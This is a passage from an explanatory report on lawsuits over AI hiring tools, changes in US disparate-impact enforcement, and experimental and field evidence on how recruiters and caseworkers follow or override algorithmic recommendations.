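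The missing ages are a serious problem for the plaintiffs, who can't calculate selection rates for older and younger applicants without them. Workday also makes a weaker argument, that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. It is weaker because most applications fail whatever software the employer uses. The plaintiffs say people sent more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and received 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. A tool could therefore considerably reduce older applicants' chances with little change in how often they are rejected.

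For the same reason, Mobley's rejections prove little by themselves. Someone with an independent 2% chance at each of 100 jobs would get no offers about 13% of the time. The evidence has to come from comparing large groups of similar applicants, preferably at employers with and without the features. On 9 March 2027 Lin will hear arguments about whether the applicants can sue together, not about whether the tools are biased.

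### Kistler v. Eightfold

Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued another vendor, Eightfold AI, in a California state court in January 2026. The case is now in federal court and includes no claim of bias. JD Supra's *Groundbreaking Lawsuit Tests Whether AI Hiring Tools Trigger FCRA Compliance* reports their allegation that Eightfold secretly combines social media profiles, location data and records of internet activity to estimate each applicant's "likelihood of success".

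The plaintiffs argue that such a score is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), the federal law on credit reports and background checks. If it is, applicants would have the right to know about the report and dispute mistakes in it, and an employer would have to give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. According to the National Law Review, the law sets damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so a vendor that scored millions of people could owe very large sums.

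Eightfold says it uses only data that candidates chose to share or that its customers provided. MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) summarises a July brief in which Eightfold argued that it is a software company and does not compile dossiers or sell reports. The case may therefore depend on where the data came from. Eightfold's argument is fairly strong if it only analyses an employer's own applications, but much weaker if it adds information from elsewhere. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised in 2024 that the law can cover such hiring scores, but withdrew the advice in May 2025.

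### The change in federal enforcement

The EEOC supported Mobley in 2024. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to use disparate impact as little as possible in civil rights enforcement, and the EEOC later moved to close complaints that relied on it. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. Those organisations include state benefits agencies, so the change reaches beyond hiring.

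The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on the law, went further on 9 June 2026, concluding that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because White candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that throwing out the results was discrimination.

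Under the office's interpretation, a hiring method counts as related to the job unless it is irrational or arbitrary. Suppose a CV-scoring tool selects 20% of White applicants and 12% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.60. The older approach would normally require the employer to have a study showing that the scores predict performance, but now the employer could probably just say that comparing CVs with a job description is a sensible way to choose people. The office also regards a neutral change as discriminatory if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A vendor that adjusted its training data to raise Black applicants' scores, much as Amsterdam did for welfare applicants, might therefore face more legal risk than one that left the disparity alone.

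A group of former EEOC leaders published a rebuttal on 1 July. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they say the opinion offers no evidence that the law pressures employers into race-based decisions, and that the Supreme Court has enforced the bans on intentional discrimination and disparate impact side by side. They also warn that the opinion would let employers use AI tools without checking that they measure what the job requires. This last objection is persuasive whatever one thinks of the constitutional argument, because a validation study also protects applicants of every race from a tool that scores them on things irrelevant to the job.

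The opinion doesn't bind the courts or change Title VII, and Mobley's age and disability claims rest on other laws. Applicants can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general jointly defended disparate impact in September. But an individual applicant has less money than the EEOC and no power to demand an employer's records before suing.

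The federal government may also soon have less information, because the EEOC (2026) proposed in July to end the reports in which larger employers give the race and sex of their workforce. It also plans to withdraw its interpretation of the 1978 guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, though the other agencies that adopted the guidelines could continue to apply them. The EEOC scheduled its final decision for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

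## Why recruiters follow algorithmic recommendations

Workday says its customers make the hiring decisions, but this protects applicants only if recruiters are willing to disagree with the software. In experiments, people often follow wrong recommendations. They also overturn many correct ones, which can just as easily keep a suitable applicant from getting a job.

### Following wrong advice and missing what the tool left out

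Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. One is the commission error, or over-reliance, in which someone follows a system's advice when it is wrong. For example, a recruiter might interview the applicant the software ranked first, even though the CV shows that the applicant lacks a licence the job requires.

In an omission error, someone overlooks a problem or an opportunity because the system didn't point it out. A recruiter who never opens the CV of a strong applicant ranked 600th makes this error. The ICO's evidence suggests that many managers are at risk of doing the same.

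A recruiter can avoid a commission error by reading the open file more critically, but can avoid an omission error only by opening files that the software gave them no reason to open.

### The flight-simulator experiments

Much of the early evidence comes from aviation research. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flying task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the detailed results.

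The 80 participants, all students, used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could make mistakes, but said the map and gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

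| Type of event | Number of events | Error rate with the aid | Error rate without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 6% | 18% |
| The aid said nothing | 6 | 41% | 3% |
| The aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 65% | No instruction to follow |
| All events | 100 | 11% | 16% |

People with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while people without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, even though the correct information was on the same screen. But they made fewer mistakes overall, because the aid helped them with the other 88 events. According to the abstract of the 1999 article, people without the aid did better, but this is true only of the events where the aid failed.

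On average, the participants thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so they did not follow it because of an inflated view of its accuracy. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task tended to make more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation among 39 people, but it suggests that someone can doubt a tool and still leave the work to it.

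In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Adding a second person to watch the instruments didn't reduce either kind of error. Neither did telling people they must verify every instruction, or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors from 64% to 43% of the wrong instructions, but had no effect on omission errors.

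### Why people stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed research on how people use automation and explained their errors mainly in terms of attention. People doing several tasks at once pay less attention to any that a machine seems to be handling. If nothing goes wrong, they have reason to check even less next time. A reliable machine seldom fails, so few experiences break the habit. Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that practice alone doesn't cure it.

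People can look at the right information without taking it in. In some experiments, participants checked the data that contradicted a recommendation and followed the recommendation anyway. An employer's record that a recruiter opened every CV therefore doesn't prove that the recruiter assessed them.

Recruiters probably have even fewer chances to notice a tool's mistakes than pilots, who can compare an instruction with a gauge, because recruiters can't look up whether an applicant would have been good at the job.

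### How many errors remain after human review

Human review can leave more mistakes than the tool makes by itself. The error rate after review is:

error after review = *e* · *a* + (1 − *e*) · *b*

Here *e* is the tool's error rate, *a* is the chance that the reviewer follows a wrong recommendation, and *b* is the chance that the reviewer overturns a right one.

Suppose a tool makes recommendations on 1,000 applications and 10% are wrong. The recruiter follows 80% of the 100 wrong recommendations, correcting 20 mistakes, but also overturns 3% of the 900 right ones, adding 27. The review therefore makes the decisions slightly worse, raising the error rate from 10% to 10.7%.

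To improve on this tool, the recruiter would have to overturn fewer than 2.2% of its correct recommendations or catch more of the wrong ones. Reviewers have more room to improve on a less accurate tool. If 30% of the recommendations were wrong, for example, the same recruiter's review would reduce the error rate to 26.1%.

The employer couldn't tell any of this from the number of overrides. In the first example, it would see that the recruiter had overturned 47 of the 1,000 recommendations, which might look like careful review. To estimate *a* and *b*, it would need applications for which it knew the right answer.

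The formula also fits Skitka's results. The aid was wrong for 12% of events. People went along with 53% of those failures, counting both kinds, and responded wrongly to 5.6% of the events the aid handled correctly. Their overall error rate was therefore 11.3%, barely better than the aid's 12%.

For applications that the recruiter never reads, *a* is 100%. The formula also counts every mistake equally, but a review that corrects a few very harmful mistakes could still be worthwhile even if it adds several minor ones.

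### Recruiters and racially biased recommendations

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would correct a tool that favoured applicants of one race. The study analysed 1,526 hiring scenarios completed by 528 people in the United States, recruited online.

In each scenario, the participant read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three applicants to interview. Two CVs had White men's names, and two had Black, Asian or Hispanic men's names, depending on which comparison the participant was assigned to. The CVs also mentioned membership of student and cultural organisations that suggested the applicant's background. The researchers gave these four applicants work histories of similar quality. The fifth applicant was clearly unqualified, so that the researchers could tell which participants weren't paying attention.

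Because there were three places and four good applicants, participants had to choose more people from one group than from the other. The 16 jobs included well-paid ones, such as nurse practitioner, and poorly paid ones, such as housekeeper.

Participants first chose without any AI advice. They then did three more scenarios with recommendations that the researchers had prepared, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias came from running CVs through three real AI models, using the method of Wilson and Caliskan's earlier audit, and the researchers also tested the same bias in reverse. The severely biased recommendations included every applicant from one group and none from the other. With both directions of bias, there were six conditions:

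| AI recommendations | Well-paid jobs: AI favoured White applicants | Well-paid jobs: people did | Poorly paid jobs: AI favoured White applicants | Poorly paid jobs: people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% | | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against White applicants | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards White applicants | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
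| Severe bias against White applicants | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

The percentages for people are the estimated chance that a participant chose more White applicants than others. Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose White and other applicants at similar rates. With moderately biased advice, their choices closely matched the AI's bias, with no statistically significant difference. They resisted severe bias a little, but still favoured the group the AI preferred in up to about 90% of cases.

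Even some participants who had a low opinion of the recommendations followed them. Among those who called them poor quality, severe bias in the recommendations against White applicants for well-paid jobs reduced the chance of choosing mostly White applicants by about 45 percentage points. Previous hiring experience didn't seem to make a difference, although the researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory.

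The experiment shows clearly that a tool's bias can carry over into a human reviewer's decisions. It is weaker evidence that people ignore their own judgment, because the four applicants were about equally good. Participants could follow the AI without choosing worse applicants, and each choice was easy to defend. The discrimination is visible only across many choices. A recruiter who reviews one shortlist at a time could therefore approve hundreds of reasonable selections that together exclude most applicants of one race.

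Real recruiters may behave differently for other reasons. The participants weren't choosing future colleagues, and nobody lost a job because of their decisions. They received a fixed payment, so careful reading earned them nothing extra. All the main applicants were men. The researchers also excluded the 15% of scenarios in which someone chose the unqualified applicant, whom the AI never recommended. This was a sensible attention check, but it may have removed some people who were ignoring the AI.

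*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory tool as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair tool showed less gender bias, though participants' own prejudices still affected those decisions. This gives employers a reason to correct a biased tool before recruiters use it, rather than rely on recruiters to notice the bias.

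Wilson and colleagues also tried a possible remedy. Before choosing applicants, some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status, similar to those used in workplace bias training. Their choices then followed racial stereotypes about 13% less. However, none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak support for such training.

### Whether a better tool makes recruiters careless

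Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* argues that recruiters may make worse decisions with a more accurate tool because they stop paying attention. Suppose that, because reading a CV closely takes effort, a recruiter does it only if there is at least a 10% chance of otherwise getting the decision wrong. They will read the CV if the tool leaves them 80% sure that an applicant is suitable, but if it leaves them 95% sure, they will accept the recommendation and be wrong about one applicant in 20.

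A more accurate tool gives confident recommendations more often, so the recruiter reads fewer CVs. In Dell'Acqua's mathematical model, someone who makes the effort always gets the right answer. Decisions are therefore perfect with a useless tool, because the recruiter reads everything, and with a perfect tool, because the recruiter doesn't need to. Mistakes occur with the tools in between, and improving such a tool can make the decisions that recruiter and tool reach together worse.

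To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform and asked each to assess 44 applications for a software engineering job. The recruiters had to judge whether each applicant was good enough at maths, and they earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Dell'Acqua knew the right answers because the applicants' details came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested their maths.

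Dell'Acqua randomly gave the recruiters no AI, a tool that was right 75% of the time, one that was right 85% of the time, or one that was always right. Recruiters knew roughly how accurate their tool was, and practised with it before the main task. These are the results for the last 32 applications, excluding 19 recruiters who failed an attention check:

| Tool | Tool's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
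|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 72% | 20 seconds |
| Weaker | 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| Stronger | 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the weaker tool spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the stronger one, a large and statistically significant difference. This supports the idea that people make less effort when they expect the tool to be right. The evidence that recruiters with the stronger tool also made worse decisions is much weaker. The two groups' accuracy on yes-or-no decisions differed by one percentage point, which chance could easily explain. Recruiters with the weaker tool scored higher on a ten-point scale that also took account of their confidence, but that result was of borderline statistical significance.

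Recruiters with high-quality AI were slightly more accurate than those without AI, but some accounts of these findings overstate the harm from better AI. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

Collins draws nearly the opposite lesson from the experiment. The stronger tool was right 85% of the time, but recruiters who used it were right only 74%, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation. Rejecting a system's advice when it is right is called under-reliance.

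For every 1,000 applications, the stronger tool was right about 850 times, recruiters disagreed with it about 260 times, and they made 744 right decisions. This implies that they corrected about 80 wrong recommendations and overturned about 180 right ones. In the formula for error after review, *a* is therefore about 48% and *b* about 22%. These estimates are rough because the published results are adjusted for differences between recruiters. The same calculation for the weaker tool implies that recruiters caught nearly all of its mistakes, which is hard to believe. But recruiters clearly lost more by rejecting good advice from the stronger tool than they gained by catching its errors. Even recruiters who knew that their tool was right more than 99% of the time followed it only 85% of the time.

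Dell'Acqua's theory doesn't fit this task well, because it assumes that people who make an effort will get the right answer. Recruiters working without AI were right only 72% of the time, less often than either imperfect tool, and it is hard to judge someone's maths from a CV even with effort. The theory would fit better where recruiters can recognise mistakes that the software can't, such as a misread qualification.

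It is also unclear why recruiters spent less time with the stronger tool. Collins points out that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figures. They described the stronger tool as performing "very well" and making "a few mistakes", and the weaker one as performing "well" and making "some mistakes". If the wording caused the difference in time, an employer could keep the better tool and describe it more cautiously.

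The perfect tool raised accuracy by 11 percentage points for experienced recruiters and 17 for less experienced ones. The weaker tool raised it by 3 points for experienced recruiters and almost nothing for the others. Experience seems to make people more independent, which helps only when the tool is poor enough for them to improve on it.

### Warnings, responsibility and the design of the dashboard

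*Check the box!* (2023), an experiment published in *Frontiers in Psychology*, tested ways to get people to check AI recommendations. Participants used a dashboard to choose suitable applicants. Some received only general information about the system, some also learned that it could make errors, and others were told they were responsible for the decision. The researchers also varied how much the dashboard summarized the applicants' data.

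People who learned about possible errors checked the information more thoroughly and felt better about their decisions. The reminder about responsibility had neither effect, which surprised the researchers. People who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants, but this doesn't prove that a warning improves choices, because careful people may both check more and choose better.

The result about responsibility seems to conflict with an earlier flight-simulator study, in which participants who were held responsible for their accuracy showed less automation bias. Holding people responsible may have a different effect from telling them they are responsible. A recruiter who expects to explain a decision to a colleague has a reason to look for evidence, while one who reads a sentence about responsibility on a screen can click past it.

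A warning may also be less effective than experience. In other experiments, people who saw a system make mistakes during training relied on it less afterwards. An employer could show new recruiters some past applications that the tool had scored wrongly. Without plenty of correctly scored applications as well, recruiters may learn to reject good advice.

*Check the box!* recommends showing recruiters less condensed data. A single suitability score gives a recruiter little to check, whereas they can compare a list of the applicant's qualifications with the CV. More detail takes longer to read, though, and a recruiter with hundreds of applications may go back to using the score. Explaining the score may also have limited benefit. Wilson and colleagues cite research in which explanations sometimes reduced over-reliance, depending on the kind of explanation and the difficulty of the task.

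### When recruiters reject good advice

Some people distrust algorithms too much. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than an algorithm's.

Recruiters have some distrust of algorithms, but it doesn't always protect them from bad advice. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, asked 694 professionals involved in screening applicants to assess two fictitious CVs, one suitable for the job and one unsuitable. Participants said they trusted a human expert's recommendations more than an algorithm's, yet they favoured the unsuitable CV when the algorithm gave bad advice. Employers therefore can't rule out automation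 bias by asking recruiters whether they trust the software.

The best evidence about overrides in real hiring comes from *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015), which studied 15 companies hiring for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Staff turnover was a serious problem at these companies. Half of the workers with a recorded departure left within 99 days.

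Some companies introduced an online test of job applicants' skills, personality and reasoning. An algorithm compared applicants' answers with those of earlier workers and rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Hiring managers could see the rating but didn't have to follow it. Because the companies introduced the test at different times in different places, researchers could compare similar hires with and without it. People hired with the test stayed in the job about 25% longer than those hired without it.

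The researchers then examined how often each of 445 managers hired against the ratings. They counted every case in which a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went without a job, and divided this by the highest number possible with the same applicants and vacancies. Suppose six green and four yellow applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. The yellow applicant got a job ahead of four greens, which counts as four exceptions. Hiring three yellows would have produced the maximum of 18, so the exception rate is 4 ÷ 18, or 22%, which is also the average in the study.

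Hoffman and colleagues found that the more often managers overruled the test, the sooner their hires left. In the companies that recorded hourly output, there was also no sign that these hires were more productive. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something useful that it had missed, those who did so more often should have hired better workers. The researchers concluded that managers often overruled it because of bias or mistaken judgment.

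An important weakness of the study is that its data show who was hired but not who received an offer. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one declined would therefore seem to have overruled the test. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing managers at the same location, but they couldn't randomly assign who could overrule the test. The result is also an average, and some exceptions were probably good decisions.

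These managers probably overruled the ratings more freely than Wilson's participants did because they had more to base an opinion on. They could interview the applicants and may have liked some of them for reasons unrelated to the work. Wilson's participants had four minutes to consider four similar CVs, so the recommendation was an easy way to choose.

An employer could respond to such results by limiting how many exceptions each manager may make, but a strict limit could conflict with laws that require meaningful human involvement, and it would block managers who have noticed a real mistake. A less drastic option is to have managers record the reason for each exception before they hire, and later compare how long those workers and others stay. If exceptions for relevant work experience turn out well and exceptions for "good fit" do not, the employer can restrict only the "good fit" exceptions.

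## How caseworkers respond to algorithmic advice

Caseworkers can probably spot bad advice more easily than recruiters can, because they can check it against the benefit rules and a family's records. Some caseworkers make these checks, but others accept almost everything the software recommends.

### The Los Angeles chatbot experiment

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested how a chatbot affects the advice that nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles give about SNAP. The 125 participants averaged about four years' experience. They help people apply and don't decide claims, but a family that gets wrong advice may not apply at all, or may fail to report income.

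Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which the rules allow only for disabled or older adults. The questions were difficult because the researchers based them on common mistakes in SNAP cases. At least two experts checked each answer.

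The researchers randomly chose 31 caseworkers to work without a chatbot. The other 94 saw a suggestion beside each of the 45 questions. An LLM had written the suggestions in advance, and the researchers controlled how many were wrong, from none to 21.

| Accuracy of the chatbot | Number of caseworkers | Accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
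| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

The best chatbots raised caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points. Even the worst helped a little, because they were right slightly more often than caseworkers alone. Caseworkers took about the same time per question with or without a chatbot.

### How one chatbot can both help and mislead

The averages include many questions that caseworkers got wrong because of the chatbot. The researchers had plausible wrong suggestions for 35 questions, which allowed them to compare answers to the same questions with good advice, bad advice and none:

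| Difficulty | Number of questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 11 | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 20 | 22% | 68% | 13% |

On easy questions, a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy from 75% to 30%, so many caseworkers got questions wrong that they would have answered correctly without it. Gosciak and colleagues call this a fall of about two-thirds, though it is closer to 60%. There were only four easy questions, but wrong suggestions also greatly reduced accuracy on the medium ones.

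Suppose caseworkers use a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, and respond to its suggestions as they did in the experiment. On 100 easy questions, the 80 correct suggestions would add about 8 right answers, but the 20 wrong ones would remove about 9. On 100 hard questions, the correct suggestions would add about 36 right answers and the wrong ones would remove 2. Across all 200 questions, caseworkers would gain about 33 right answers, but they would do slightly worse on the easy ones.

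The accuracy a chatbot needs in order to help is:

minimum accuracy = (*u* − *w*) ÷ (*c* − *w*)

Here *u* is caseworkers' accuracy without a suggestion, *c* is their accuracy with a correct one, and *w* is their accuracy with a wrong one. The result is about 17% for hard questions, 56% for medium ones and 81% for easy ones. An agency should therefore test a chatbot separately on routine questions, where its mistakes do the most harm, though real chatbots may well make fewer mistakes on those.

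### Why the gains levelled off

Caseworkers with the best chatbots scored 76%, but would have scored at least 96% if they had followed every suggestion. On hard questions, those with a perfectly accurate chatbot were right only 65% of the time. Gosciak and colleagues call this gap the "AI underreliance plateau".

Caseworkers' estimates of a chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its real accuracy. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and how often they agreed with it didn't change significantly with its quality. People who reject a fixed share of suggestions reject more correct ones as the chatbot improves.

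The evidence that the gains flattened is much weaker than the evidence for the wide gap between the best chatbots and their users. Accuracy rose by only 3 percentage points between the middle group of chatbots and the best, but the middle group had just 17 caseworkers, so a steady improvement could look like a plateau by chance.

The researchers suggest telling caseworkers how accurate the chatbot is, or quoting the relevant rule beside each answer. Accuracy figures may not be enough, since recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study still rejected some advice from a tool they knew was almost always right. A quoted rule seems more useful because caseworkers can check the answer against it. The experiment couldn't show how often they would check, because the researchers had asked them not to use Google or other outside help, so it mainly tested whether they could recognise a wrong answer from memory.

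### The 14-week pilot

The experiment was modelled on a real chatbot from Nava, a company that builds software for public services. Nava's chatbot answered 85% of the study's questions correctly when they were multiple-choice and 76% when they were open-ended, which is closer to how caseworkers would use it.

*Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a pilot in which 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County could use the chatbot at work. About 65% of them did, asking an average of 14 questions each over 14 weeks, and use declined over time. Nava staff carried out the evaluation with university researchers, and they couldn't establish whether the chatbot made the job less burdensome. They also report a 40% improvement in accuracy, but this comes from the experiment rather than the pilot and is presumably a relative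 increase, from 49% to about 69%.

Some caseworkers forgot about Nava PBC's AI chatbot because they checked benefits only once or twice a month, according to *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025). Others felt they already knew the answer, worried that its rules were out of date, or preferred official websites. Those who used it liked that it showed its sources, and some used it to double-check the steps they planned to recommend.

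Caseworkers who consult the chatbot only when unsure are probably safer than those who see a suggestion with every question, as they did in the experiment. A wrong answer does less harm when the caseworker didn't know the right one anyway. But a caseworker who is confident and mistaken won't ask, so they won't see the chatbot's answer even when it is right.

Staff used the chatbot more often in organisations that took an active part in training and kept encouraging them to use it. Organisations that handled clients quickly also used it more than those that worked with the same clients for a long time. An agency can therefore influence how often staff consult a tool, though staff who use it often don't necessarily use it well.

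### AI drafts for unemployment claims in Colorado

Magesh and colleagues ran a trial of an AI tool with eight people who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. When it is unclear why someone left a job, these adjudicators send follow-up questions to the worker or the employer. The tool suggested topics and drafted the questions, and the adjudicators could edit or delete them.

The adjudicators worked on real past claims, using the tool in some weeks and not in others. Reviewers then compared the questionnaires without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But it saved an average of only four seconds per questionnaire, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the reviewers did not clearly prefer the AI-assisted versions.

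This wasn't because the adjudicators accepted poor drafts. All eight said it was important to edit them, and on complicated claims the editing cancelled out the time saved. The tool did seem to help two adjudicators, who said it often suggested topics they would have missed. Without the tool, reviewers preferred the other adjudicators' questionnaires to theirs, but with it the difference disappeared. Two people are too few to show who would benefit in general.

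The trial also had no backlog of claims. Even without AI, the adjudicators wrote better questionnaires than staff had originally sent for the same claims. Reviewers preferred the trial versions in 56% of comparisons and the originals in 26%. Unedited AI drafts also tended to do better than the originals, although there were only 90 comparisons. The tool might therefore be more useful in an overloaded office, but staff there would have less time to remove its mistakes.

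### Advice that fits a stereotype

People may also follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned, a pattern called selective adherence. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, tested for this in the Netherlands. They also tested whether people automatically defer to algorithms.

In an experiment with 605 people, participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some of them that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants who were told it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who were told it came from an expert.

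Another experiment, with 904 people, confirmed this and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The results did not differ significantly between algorithmic and human advice, so the problem wasn't specific to algorithms.

The researchers then repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. They again found no special deference to algorithms, but this time they found no selective adherence either. They think the scandal made civil servants more aware of discrimination. This is plausible, but they had not tested civil servants before the scandal, so they can't rule out that this group was always less prone to selective adherence.

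Participants could have trusted the algorithm and experts equally but trusted both too much, so the lack of special deference to the algorithm doesn't mean that they checked its advice properly.

Selective adherence can lead to discriminatory decisions even when the tool is fair. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 100 claimants from a minority and 100 from the majority. If caseworkers accept 60 of the flags on minority claimants and 40 of those on majority claimants, the minority suffers 50% more wrongful decisions. An audit of the tool alone would miss this disparity, because the tool made the same number of mistakes about each group.

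### A faulty child-welfare score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides some of the best evidence that caseworkers can resist bad advice. Workers on its child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored reports from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child would be placed outside the home or that someone would report the family again. If the placement score was 18 or more, workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

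The county later discovered that a software fault had miscalculated some of the inputs to the scores, often recording them as zero. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the ones the tool should have given.

The workers took the tool's scores into account. After it was introduced, they still investigated about 45% of reports, but chose more of those with high scores. Among reports whose correct score was high enough to require a supervisor's approval for dismissal, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

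Workers were also more likely to depart from the scores when the scores were wrong. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool marked as needing approval to dismiss, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. After investigating these underrated reports, the county offered services to the family in more than half of cases, compared with 15% for the others.

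A "correct" score in this study is only what the tool would have calculated from the right data. It doesn't prove that a child was in danger, so not all of the 57% are mistakes. Something said in the call could justify an investigation whatever the score.

The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records, including its history with child welfare services. Those records still contained the correct history when the fault turned part of it into a zero. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

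Workers therefore didn't have to notice the fault to correct for it. If they formed their own view from the call and the records, it would agree more with the correct score than with the faulty one. A mistake in the records would have been harder to correct for, because both they and the tool would have relied on it. De-Arteaga and colleagues also question whether people hired after the tool arrived, who have never worked without a score, would do as well.

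The researchers found no sign that workers were more willing to follow high scores for Black children or for families in poor neighbourhoods. This eases concern about selective adherence in this office, but it doesn't show that the scores were fair.

### Polish job centres

Clerks in Polish job centres almost never changed the results of software that sorted unemployed people into three groups. The software, used from 2014, relied on 24 pieces of information, such as age, gender, disability and interview answers. A person's group determined what help they could apply for. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that about two-thirds of people were in the middle group, which got most of the resources. Around 30% were in a group for people with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction. This group was formally excluded from most employment programmes, according to *Changing social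 citizenship through information technology*.

The software was supposed to be advisory, and clerks could refuse its result. Early statistics suggest that they did so in just under 1% of cases, and another estimate is 0.6%. Yet in a government evaluation, 44% of job centres said the profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% thought it should change, so approval of the system does not explain why clerks rarely refused its results.

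AlgorithmWatch says that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider results in detail, and that they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Both would make it easier to accept a result. Changing a doubtful profile takes extra time and makes the clerk personally responsible, while only the unemployed person benefits. A clerk who accepts it can move on to the next person and blame the computer if it turns out to be wrong.

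It is hard to say whether lack of time or fear was the main reason clerks accepted doubtful results. With more staff, they would have changed more results if the main problem was time, but not if it was fear. Offices with the same software used it very differently, depending on their organisational culture. In many, the software's result in effect determined the decision, while in others staff treated it as one part of a wider assessment. This suggests that managers' attitudes mattered, although the offices may also have had different workloads.

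The low rate of changes may also understate the clerks' influence. They had to match what a person said to fixed options, such as a list of 22 possible obstacles to finding work. A clerk could sometimes get a different profile by choosing a different option, and this wouldn't count as changing the result. AlgorithmWatch notes that clerks sometimes adjusted decisions to meet the person's expectations.

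Sztandar-Sztanderska's *How Context Matters* (2025) found that policy, the organisation, professional skills and the technology all affected how well Polish clerks could oversee the system. *Human in the Loop* (2025), ITA's summary of her work, says that the clerks relied on the algorithm too much. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018 because parliament had not set out in law which data the system could use, and the government decided to abolish it by December 2019.

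### Which working conditions encourage checking

The amount of information, time and support that staff had differed greatly between these settings:

| Setting | What staff could check | Pressure on staff | How they responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles experiment | Only their own knowledge | No clients waiting | Followed many wrong suggestions and rejected many right ones |
| Colorado trial | The worker's and employer's accounts | No backlog | Edited the drafts |
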